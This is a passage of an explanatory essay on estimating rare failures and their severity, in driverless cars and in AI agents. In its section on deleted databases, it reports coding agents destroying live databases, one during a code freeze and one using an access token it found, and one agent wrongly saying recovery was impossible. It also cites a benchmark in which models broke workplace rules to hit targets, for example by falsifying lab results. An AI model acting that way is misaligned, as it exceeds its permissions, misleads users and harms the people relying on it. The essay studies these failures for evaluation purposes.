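Even a correct estimate of the failure rate doesn't show how much further testing will improve a system. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides by a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a driverless car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, so 99.9999% of miles pass without one. World A has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. World B has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

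The developer drives a billion miles in each world and then fixes every fault the cars encountered. Either way, the log contains about 1,000 surprises. In World A, each type appeared about ten times, so the developer has almost certainly seen and fixed them all. In World B, the cars encountered only about 1% of the types. The other 99% remain, and the cars now go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

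If a type occurs m times on average during a test of a given length, the chance that it never appears is e⁻ᵐ. This gives the expected results for other distances:

| Test miles | Surprises met | Risk remaining in World A | Miles per surprise in World A after fixes | Risk remaining in World B | Miles per surprise in World B after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 37% | 2.7 million | 99.9% | 1.001 million |
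| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.005% | 22 billion | 99% | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | Almost none | Almost no surprises | 90% | 1.1 million |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | Almost none | Almost no surprises | 37% | 2.7 million |

World B has a heavy tail, meaning that very many situations, each rare, together make up too much of the risk to ignore. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the vehicles and fixing the failures that occur.

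Koopman labelled the heavy tail with a question mark in 2018, and nobody has counted the surprises in the real world. Software offers some indirect evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time. They also analysed the test record of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The system improved much more than it would have in World B, where so short a test would have achieved almost nothing, but each further improvement still required more testing than the one before.

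One reason to expect a heavy tail in driving is that familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for both. It can pass the fixed sign once the way is clear, but it must wait for the worker to turn the other sign round. A car could have seen thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs in training and still confuse the two.

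Koopman also compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The chance of winning the top prize in Powerball, an American lottery, is about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets would probably contain no jackpot. By the rule of three, that sample could only show that the chance is below about 3 in a million, nearly 900 times the true figure. Someone who estimated the average payout from the sample would leave out the largest prize.

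Every fix is also assumed to work in both worlds. Koopman notes that retraining sometimes fails to remove a fault, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. If half the fixes failed in World A, the billion-mile test would only double the distance between surprises, to 2 million miles. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't without running the changed software for a long time.

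### Estimating what testers have not seen

A developer doesn't know in advance which of the two worlds its cars are in, but it can find some evidence in the test log. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of observations so far that belong to types seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

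After a billion miles in World B, the log of 1,000 surprises contains about 990 types that appeared once and five that appeared twice. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be new is therefore 990 ÷ 1,000, or 99%. In World A, almost every type has appeared several times, so the estimate is close to zero. Both estimates are very close to the truth, and the developer can calculate them without knowing how many types exist.

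The method works because of a link between the types seen once and those not seen at all. Suppose a type occurs at a rate of r per mile and the test lasts T miles. The chance of seeing it exactly once is rT × e⁻ʳᵀ. The chance of not seeing it is e⁻ʳᵀ, and if it is unseen, it adds r to the rate of future surprises. Its expected contribution to that rate is therefore r × e⁻ʳᵀ, which is the chance of seeing it exactly once divided by T. Adding up all the types gives:

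Rate of surprises from unseen types ≈ number of types seen once ÷ miles driven

In World B, this is 990 surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles. That matches the rate that remains after all the fixes.

The estimate is less informative early in a test. After 10 million miles, the cars have met about ten surprises in either world. About nine of them are the only one of their type so far in World A, and all ten are in World B, which is too small a difference for the developer to tell the worlds apart reliably. After 100 million miles, the difference is clear, with an estimate of about 37% in World A and nearly 100% in World B.

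The result also depends on how engineers sort surprises into types. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa on a highway could be three types seen once each, or one type, large debris, seen three times. The useful types are those in which a single fix handles every member. If each fix in World B also handled 99 related types, there would in effect be 1,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles. A billion-mile test would then remove about 63% of the risk, and the cars would go 2.7 million miles between surprises. So a system that generalises well from each failure can improve much faster than one would expect from Koopman's numbers. But a developer that merges types too freely will get a low estimate without making the car any safer.

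### Whether the shape of the tail matters

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, object to the usual emphasis on long tails, arguing that the shape of the distribution is "not essential". They see the main difficulty, which they call the curse of rarity, as the combination of rare dangerous events and the very large number of variables needed to describe the environment in which they occur, including weather, roads and other people's behaviour.

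Liu and Feng's argument is mainly about how neural networks learn. During training, an algorithm repeatedly uses a batch of examples to estimate which change to the network would improve it. Liu and Feng consider a case in which only one example in a million is safety-critical and the rest add only noise that averages to zero. Under their assumptions, an estimate that uses all the data has at least a million times the variance of one that uses only the critical examples, so the useful information is in the data but hard to detect. They add that existing methods for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas safety-critical perception in driving often exceeds a million to 1. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

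Liu and Feng are right that the shape of the tail doesn't matter for measuring the overall failure rate. The rule of three requires the same number of failure-free miles in Koopman's World A and World B, because their total failure rates are equal. The shape does matter for repairs, because fixing the surprises found in a billion miles of testing nearly eliminates them in one world but barely reduces them in the other.

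Liu and Feng propose, among other remedies, making AI systems better at reasoning and generalising so that they need fewer examples. They note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. Drivers must therefore handle most unusual situations without having practised them, which suggests that a self-driving car need not encounter every type of surprise in a heavy tail before it can respond safely.

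### Failures that barely move the average

In *Driving The Long Tail* (May 2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, argue that developers also aim at the wrong target. They describe a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Because this scenario is so rare, software that fails every time it happens may still have a good average time between failures, and the failures add almost nothing to the average error that training tries to reduce.

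Suppose the car fails whenever it meets a fallen rider, which happens once per 100 million miles, and fails once per million miles from other causes. Fallen riders then raise its failure rate from 1 to 1.01 per million miles, a difference few tests could detect. But a fleet that drives a billion miles a year would meet about ten fallen riders and fail each time.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training the system on its worst scenario instead of its overall average:

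Average objective: minimise the expected error over all driving

Worst-scenario objective: minimise the largest expected error in any one scenario

Mobileye still averages within each scenario, over many variations of the same situation, so that a single odd image or wrong label doesn't dominate the training. It finds the scenarios with an AI agent called Meteor, which examines a failure, describes a possible cause in words, such as a pedestrian whose legs are hidden, and searches a large collection of driving footage for similar cases. If the driving system also does much worse than average on those, Meteor treats the failure as reproducible and adds the cases to the training data. When Meteor can't find enough real footage, it generates more.

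The companion post *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why collecting more ordinary data works slowly. In its simplified model, the number of training steps needed to learn a rare case grows with the square of its rarity, so a case ten times rarer takes 100 times as many steps. The post also cites language models, whose error falls very slowly as data grows. If error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, cutting the error to a hundredth requires 10²⁰ times as much data.

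Both authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since they help run Mobileye and the main post promotes its tool, Meteor. The post gives examples of failures that Meteor found, but no figures for how much safer the cars became. However, the argument about averages doesn't depend on the tool, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

The worst-scenario objective does not account for how often each scenario occurs. It gives an aircraft on a highway the same importance as a pedestrian stepping off a bus, so effort spent on the aircraft could leave the more common danger unaddressed. Like an unweighted coverage percentage, the result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the scenarios. For a fixed pattern of use, ten failures involving fallen riders add no more to the expected number of failures than ten unrelated mistakes. They may still deserve special attention because one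 repair could prevent all ten, and because the failure would become much more common if the company expanded to a city with more motorcycles. An evaluator can reasonably report both the weighted average and the worst scenarios, with an estimate of how often each of those scenarios occurs.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Testers can avoid waiting for rare events by producing more of them in a simulator and correcting for the excess. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in one of every 10,000 merges, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of these cases and in no others. The crash rate is then one per million merges. An ordinary simulation of 100,000 merges would probably contain no crashes.

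The tester can instead make half of the simulated merges dangerous. The same 100,000 runs then include 50,000 dangerous merges and about 500 crashes. Because dangerous merges are 5,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 500 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 100,000, or one crash per million merges, based on hundreds of crashes instead of none. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

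O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied an adaptive form of importance sampling to a complete self-driving system, including its neural networks for perception and control. In a highway scenario, this method estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary random simulation. They put its speed at 10 to 300 times that of real-world testing for each processor used, so 100 processors would make it 1,000 to 30,000 times as fast.

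The gains are harder to get in more complicated settings. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that the errors of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most of these methods for driverless cars apply only to simple scenarios. A related method, importance splitting, divides a rare event into stages. If one drive in 1,000 leads to a near miss, and one near miss in 1,000 leads to a crash, a tester can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get one in a million. The tester still has to choose useful stages, which is difficult in heavy traffic. Liu and Feng have also trained simulated background cars to create dangerous situations, using only the safety-critical moments in the data, and report that this greatly reduces the variance in training.

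All these methods depend on the simulator containing the danger. A simulator with no hand-held stop signs will estimate the risk from them as zero, however many times it runs. Koopman makes the same objection in his slides, noting that simulation tests only what its designers have thought of. In World A, designers could probably build all 100 types of surprise into a simulator once they had seen them on the road, but in World B they would be missing nearly all of them.

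### Counting evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation of 275 million miles assumes that the developer knows nothing about the car before it starts driving. In practice, engineers have simulated the car, inspected its design and perhaps added a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to count such evidence without exaggerating it, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

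Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test begins. Few engineers could justify one in detail. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. They then consider every distribution that fits this belief and use the one that leads to the least confidence after the test.

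For a clean record of n miles, the resulting confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is:

θe⁻ᵍⁿ ÷ (θe⁻ᵍⁿ + (1 − θ)e⁻ʰⁿ)

Here θ is the confidence before the test, g is the fatality rate the engineers aimed for, and h is the human rate. With θ at 90%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ at 10%, it needs 476 million. An engineer who began with 95% confidence would need no test driving. The reduction in miles comes from the earlier evidence and is only as sound as that evidence. A regulator would need to ask what justifies 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times as safe as a human driver.

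A death during the test is also much more damaging under this method. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. With that limit, a single death raises the distance required under the 90% belief from 69 million miles to roughly 1.6 billion. This is because, after a death, the least favourable distribution is one in which the car is almost perfect if the engineers were right, so the death is strong evidence that they were wrong.

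Like the rule of three, these calculations treat the car and its surroundings as unchanging. In a December 2025 discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a professional mailing list, a safety engineer conceded that such assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculations as a check. If a company's evidence would not support its claim even under the best possible conditions, the claim is too optimistic.

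The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a driverless car should abandon a planned manoeuvre. The software can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. In one example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only that four failures had occurred, an assessor couldn't tell whether the software had missed four dangers or none. Salako and Muhammad found that even trying to use such incomplete data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

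### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Tests of language models can show how close a request came to producing a harmful answer, which is evidence that road tests don't provide. A model usually produces its answers partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. A tester who runs the request once learns only which of the two happened. Running it many times, or using the probabilities the model assigns to each word, lets the tester measure how likely a harmful answer was.

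In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures in tests far larger than the ones they had run. They call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Most requests have a very low probability, and the danger is often concentrated in the few with the highest. They found that these highest values tend to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, which let them extrapolate to larger tests.

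For example, suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 one of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues use, it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have shown no failures, yet one request among 100,000 would make the model fail after a few dozen attempts.

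The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their untuned base versions. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts of the single riskiest request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

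Each forecast relies on only the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so a different sample can change it noticeably. The method also assumes that later requests will come from the same distribution as the test. Attackers who learn from each failed attempt would violate that assumption, and Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt. The method therefore extends a test's results to more requests of the same kind, but is little help in predicting failures on kinds that nobody has tried.

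Importance sampling can also reduce the number of answers that testers need for each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares it with ordinary repeated sampling on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that models should refuse. For most requests, an estimate from 1,000 answers using importance sampling agreed closely with one from 10,000 ordinary answers. This comparison can confirm the method only for failures common enough to appear among the 10,000 ordinary answers. If none of those answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three, which is 300 harmful answers if a model receives the same request a million times.

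## How much harm each failure does

Even an accurate failure rate can rank two systems in the wrong order if their failures differ in severity, which is how much harm each failure does. For example, if System A handles 99% of cases and System B handles only 95%, System A can still do more harm overall if its failures are far more severe.

| System | Cases handled | Cost of each failure | Expected loss per case |
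|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1,000 units | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units |
| B | 95% | 10 units | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units |

System A fails one-fifth as often as System B but loses 20 times as much in total. To match System B's total loss by failing less often, it would have to handle 99.95% of cases. Its owner could get the same result at the current failure rate by reducing the loss per failure from 1,000 units to 50.

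Differences this large are realistic for AI agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that one failure may return results in the wrong format while another deletes a company's live database, and that standard accuracy scores count them equally. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed grade severity.

### Three deleted databases

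In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a code freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The agent's wrong answer was a second failure, and it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had accepted it.

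A case from April 2026 is better documented, because the hosting company published its own account. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's programming interface carried out the command at once, although someone deleting the same data on its website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

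PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, Euronews (2026) reported. During the outage, the founder, Jer Crane, said that the latest recoverable backup was three months old and that all reservations since then were gone, according to Information Age. Railway later recovered all the data. Its backups had survived, but the deletion had made them look unavailable.

Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

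These three agents made much the same mistake, and a coverage percentage would count each as one failed task. The harm depended mostly on the model's setup, such as its permissions and the state of the backups. Suppose an agent deletes a live database once in every 100,000 tasks. If the loss is permanent and costs $500,000, deletions cost an average of $5 per task. If someone can undo the deletion for $500 of staff time, the average is half a cent. Railway improved its setup by extending the 48-hour undo to its programming interface, and Replit did so by automatically separating test databases from live ones. A severity estimate therefore applies to a model in a particular installation, and a buyer with worse backups can't rely on the seller's figure.

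The incidents provide little evidence of how often such deletions happen, because news reports focus on the worst outcomes and omit the number of tasks that agents finished without damage.

### Risk as a set of answers

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets (s, p, x), one for each possible scenario, where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it would cause. In the notation used earlier, p corresponds to u × f and x to c.

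Here is an invented set for a customer service agent:

| What can happen (s) | Probability per task (p) | Loss (x) | Chance of a loss at least this large | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong format | 4% | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong answer that staff must correct | 0.9% | 20 | 1% | 10% |
| Refund to the wrong customer | 0.099% | 500 | 0.1% | 29% |
| Permanent deletion of customer records | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.001% | 58% |

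The agent handles 95% of tasks and loses an average of about 1.7 units per task. Only one failure in 5,000 is a deletion, but deletions cause 58% of the expected loss. Preventing them would eliminate that share of the loss but raise coverage only to 95.001%. Fixing the formatting errors instead would raise coverage to 99% but reduce the expected loss by only 2%.

Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of the fourth column against the third a risk curve. They argue that the risk is the whole curve, and that its average leaves out too much. They are objecting to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, so their objection also applies to the formula u × f × c.

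Suppose one agent fails in 10% of tasks and loses 10 units each time, while another fails in 0.01% of tasks and loses 10,000 units each time. Both lose 1 unit per task on average. Over 1,000 tasks, the first agent will almost certainly lose between 700 and 1,300 units. The second has about a 90% chance of losing nothing and about a 10% chance of losing at least 10,000. A small firm with 5,000 units in the bank should prefer the first agent, even though its coverage is 90% and the other's is 99.99%. A large firm that can absorb an occasional loss of 10,000 units has little reason to prefer either agent, so the average loss is an adequate summary for that firm.

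It also causes confusion when people use "severity" to mean the worst possible loss. Yellman (2000), in *The Three Facets of Risk*, warned that this can make conclusions much too optimistic or too pessimistic. For the agent in the table, multiplying the 5% chance of any failure by the worst loss gives 5,000 units per task, about 3,000 times the true average. Counting only the worst event, at its own probability, gives 1 unit per task, when the true average is 1.7.

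Kaplan and Garrick also answer the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They add a category called "other" and ask what probability the evidence supports for it. The Good–Turing method can help because it estimates how often new types of failure will appear, but it doesn't estimate how severe they will be.

### When a few failures cause most of the harm

The average loss is hard to measure when it depends on rare, severe events. Suppose an evaluator runs the agent from the table on 10,000 tasks and records every loss. There is about a 90% chance that no deletion occurs, and the measured average is then close to 0.7 units per task. If one deletion occurs, the average is about 10.7. A test of this size is very unlikely to produce a result near the true average of 1.7.

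Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of failures account for most of the harm, even if they all have the same cause. The emphasis is different in Koopman's World B, where very many rare situations together made up the risk.

A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which m is the smallest possible loss and the exponent a sets how quickly large losses become rare:

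Chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)ᵃ

Average loss = a × m ÷ (a − 1), if a is greater than 1

When the exponent a is 1.1, half of all failures cause less than 1.9 times the minimum loss, but the average loss is 11 times the minimum, and the worst 1% of failures cause about 66% of the total. The average is also very sensitive to a. It drops to 6 times the minimum if a is 1.2, and is infinite if a is 1 or less. To halve the typical error in the estimated average, an evaluator must observe about 2,000 times as many failures when a is 1.1, compared with four times as many for ordinary losses.

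Real losses can't exceed some limit, such as the value of the company, so their average is finite. An evaluator still faces the same practical difficulty if that limit is far above any loss in the test log. It isn't clear how closely the losses from AI failures follow this model. The database deletions show that similar mistakes can do very different amounts of harm, but three cases are too few to establish the shape of the distribution.

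Finance has measures for this situation. Value at risk is the loss that a stated share of cases will not exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. For the agent in the table, the value at risk for 99.99% of tasks is 500 units, the cost of a wrong refund. The worst 0.01% of tasks has nine wrong refunds for every deletion, so the expected shortfall is 10,450 units (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 100,000). If each deletion cost 10 million units instead of 100,000, the value at risk would still be 500, but the expected shortfall would rise to about a million. If engineers prevented all deletions, the expected shortfall would fall to 500.

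Expected shortfall is useful for a firm that needs to know how much harm a bad day could do, but it does not solve the shortage of data. In a test of 10,000 tasks, the worst 0.01% is a single task. Even a million tasks would contain only about ten deletions. The evaluator also has to choose the cutoff, and a developer could pick one that makes its product look good. The Princeton researchers recommend publishing the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average. A reader who has the full distribution can calculate the shortfall at any cutoff. In their own study of AI agents, the researchers exclude safety from the overall reliability score.

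### Limits that depend on severity

Safety engineers usually estimate how much harm a failure could do before they set the failure rate they will allow. In the process industries, they assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to each protective function, such as a valve that shuts off fuel when pressure gets too high. An Engineers Ireland overview gives the failure limits for each level in one form for equipment that acts only on demand and in another for equipment that runs continuously. The on-demand limits convert directly into coverage percentages.

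| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Share of demands handled | Dangerous failures allowed per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

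On the safety integrity level (SIL) scale, 99% reliability is the boundary between the two lowest levels. Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and a safety valve must release it. If an explosion would kill a worker and the company tolerates one every 50,000 years, the valve may fail on only 1 demand in 5,000, which requires SIL 3. If the explosion would only ruin some equipment and the company tolerates one every 500 years, the valve may fail on 1 demand in 50, which requires only SIL 1. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the lowest failure rate anyone can claim for a system in continuous use is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

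Under the standard ISO 26262, carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the level depends on how severe the injury could be (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm (controllability). The standard grades severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, with 3 the hardest to control. In its table, grades that add up to 10 give level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

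Koopman and Widen warn that controllability is a problem for cars without a driver. A fault scores 8, or level B, if it could kill (3), occurs in a very common situation (4) and could be corrected by almost any driver (1). If the car has no driver and nobody else can prevent the crash, the controllability score rises from 1 to 3, so the total is 10 and the same fault needs level D.

ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks from separate hazards. Suppose a car has 1,000 hazards, each of which causes one death per 10 billion miles. Each looks negligible, but together they cause one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the death rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. UL 4600, a newer standard for driverless vehicles, strongly recommends totalling the risk. It also counts damage to property and the environment, whereas ISO 26262 counts only injury to people.

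In aviation, the limit on each potentially fatal failure is derived from a limit on total accidents. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the allowance equally among them, so the limit for each is once in a billion hours. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, every one could meet that limit and the aircraft could still have an accident every 2 million hours on average. Less serious failures have looser limits, commonly once in 10 million hours for hazardous failures and once in 100,000 hours for major ones.

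A company could set stricter limits on an AI agent's more harmful failures. It might allow formatting errors in 5% of tasks, wrong refunds in 0.1% and permanent deletions in one task per million. By the rule of three, testing could confirm the last limit only after 3 million tasks without a deletion. It would be cheaper to deny the agent permission to delete anything permanently, and then test whether that restriction works.

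### Whether severity can be scored

Critics of severity scores object that they present value judgements as measurements. The engineering standard ISO 26262 partly supports this objection, since it defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which no test can determine. But leaving severity out is also a value judgement. A plain percentage gives a misformatted date the same weight as a destroyed database, which is harder to defend than almost any rough estimate of severity.

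Evaluators can also agree on a ranking without agreeing on exactly how much harm each failure does. System A, with 99% coverage, is worse than System B, with 95%, if each of A's failures does more than five times as much harm as each of B's. People who put the ratio at 20, 100 and 1,000 would all choose System B. If a ranking changes within the range of reasonable estimates, the evaluator should not report it as settled.

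Ordinal scores rank items without showing how far apart they are, so multiplying them can put hazards in the wrong order. Many companies score the likelihood and severity of each hazard from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A hazard with severity 5 and likelihood 1 gets a score of 5, while one with severity 2 and likelihood 3 gets 6, so the second seems more urgent. But if each step in severity means ten times the harm and each step in likelihood means ten times the probability, the first hazard has ten times the expected harm of the second (10⁵ × 10¹ against 10² × 10³).

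In that case, the company should have added the scores. When every step multiplies the real quantity by the same factor, the scores behave like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Adding gives 6 for the first hazard and 5 for the second, which ranks them correctly. The pattern in the ASIL table is defensible for the same reason, provided that each of its steps multiplies the real quantity by roughly the same factor.

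Averages of ordinal scores have a similar weakness, as a test of AI agents shows. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces. Each workplace had two versions, and in both, breaking a rule would help to meet a performance target. In one workplace, a model recruiting patients for a clinical trial could reach its quota by falsifying laboratory results. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation.

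| Model | Runs with a violation | Average severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 2.56 |

GPT-5.5 broke the rules more often than Llama 4 Maverick, but its average severity was less than half as high. The averages imply that the ranking reverses largely because of runs that didn't count as violations. Even if all 12 of Llama's violations scored the maximum of 5, its other 62 runs must have averaged at least 1, while GPT-5.5's other 63 runs averaged no more than 0.1. Which model did worse therefore depends on how many careless runs are as bad as one deliberate violation, which the scale doesn't establish.

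Li and colleagues use the violation rate as their main measure, partly because it is less sensitive to how strictly each judge scores. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run was a violation. Severity still added information in comparisons of newer and older models. For the GLM family, the violation rate fell from 30.4% to 25.0%, which is within the range of chance, but the average severity fell from 1.96 to 0.92, which is more than chance would likely explain.

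Some comparisons don't depend on how much worse one level is than another. Claude Opus 4.7's average implies that one of its 80 runs scored 1 and the rest scored 0. For every score from 1 up to Grok 4.20's worst, Opus had a smaller share of runs at or above that score than Grok did. Opus therefore does better whatever numbers an evaluator assigns to the levels, as long as higher levels are worse. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, Opus's risk curve is never above Grok's. When two models' curves cross, as they may for GPT-5.5 and Llama, someone has to decide how much worse one level is than another.

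### Who bears the harm

Two systems can also cause the same kind of harm to different people. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, every person killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman does not expect this to happen, but uses the example to show that a lower total does not by itself make a system acceptable.

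The example is persuasive, but it combines several things that people might object to, one of which is that the victims are children. If each child loses 70 years of life and today's average victim loses about 37, the annual loss still falls by about half, from 1.5 million years to 700,000. For severity weights alone to reverse the conclusion, a child's death would have to count as more than about four times as bad as an average road death today.

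Another possible reason for the outrage is that all the deaths have the same cause, which looks easy to fix. Cars that slowed down near schools and stopped at red lights would save nearly all of the 10,000. Much of the outrage may come from comparing 10,000 deaths with almost none, instead of with 40,000. People who want to minimise total deaths would share that outrage, since no other repair would save as many lives. They would disagree with Koopman only if the fault can't be fixed before the cars go into service. In that case, each month of delay would result in a net 2,500 additional deaths.

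Koopman rejects the reply that saving 30,000 lives must count as a success and that critics are demanding perfection. A stronger version of the reply is that the people saved are as real as the children killed, although nobody can name them, and that everyone who grows up under the new system goes through the dangerous school years once. If about 50 million schoolchildren shared the risk equally, each would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed each year, or about 0.26% over 13 years of school. At today's average rate, an American has roughly a 0.9% chance of dying on the road over 80 years. A person who knew nothing else about their life would therefore be safer being born into the driverless world.

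This reply doesn't hold for today's children, who take on a much greater risk while today's adults escape theirs. It is even weaker in Koopman's second example, in which wealthy passengers face no risk and the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to 22,600, while total deaths would fall by more than 40%. People who can't afford the rides may remain pedestrians all their lives, so the risks don't even out over time. The case for looking at who bears the harm is therefore stronger in this less dramatic example. It also applies to any company that reports only a total, including Waymo with its injury figures.

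Koopman instead proposes setting several thresholds and requiring a system to meet all of them. Self-driving cars must be no more dangerous overall than comparable human-driven ones, must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and must obey traffic laws unless there is good reason not to. Koopman rejects a single weighted score because it allows gains for one group to outweigh losses for another. Part of the argument is a prediction about what the public will accept, which the essay supports with a guess about newspaper headlines rather than survey data.

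A strict threshold could block a system that would save 30,000 lives a year because it slightly increased the danger to one small group. Thresholds can also produce false alarms. If a regulator checks 20 groups separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be at greater risk when none is. Koopman's condition applies only to a "substantive" increase, so a regulator would have to decide in advance how large an increase counts and how much evidence to require.

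## Base rates and rare events

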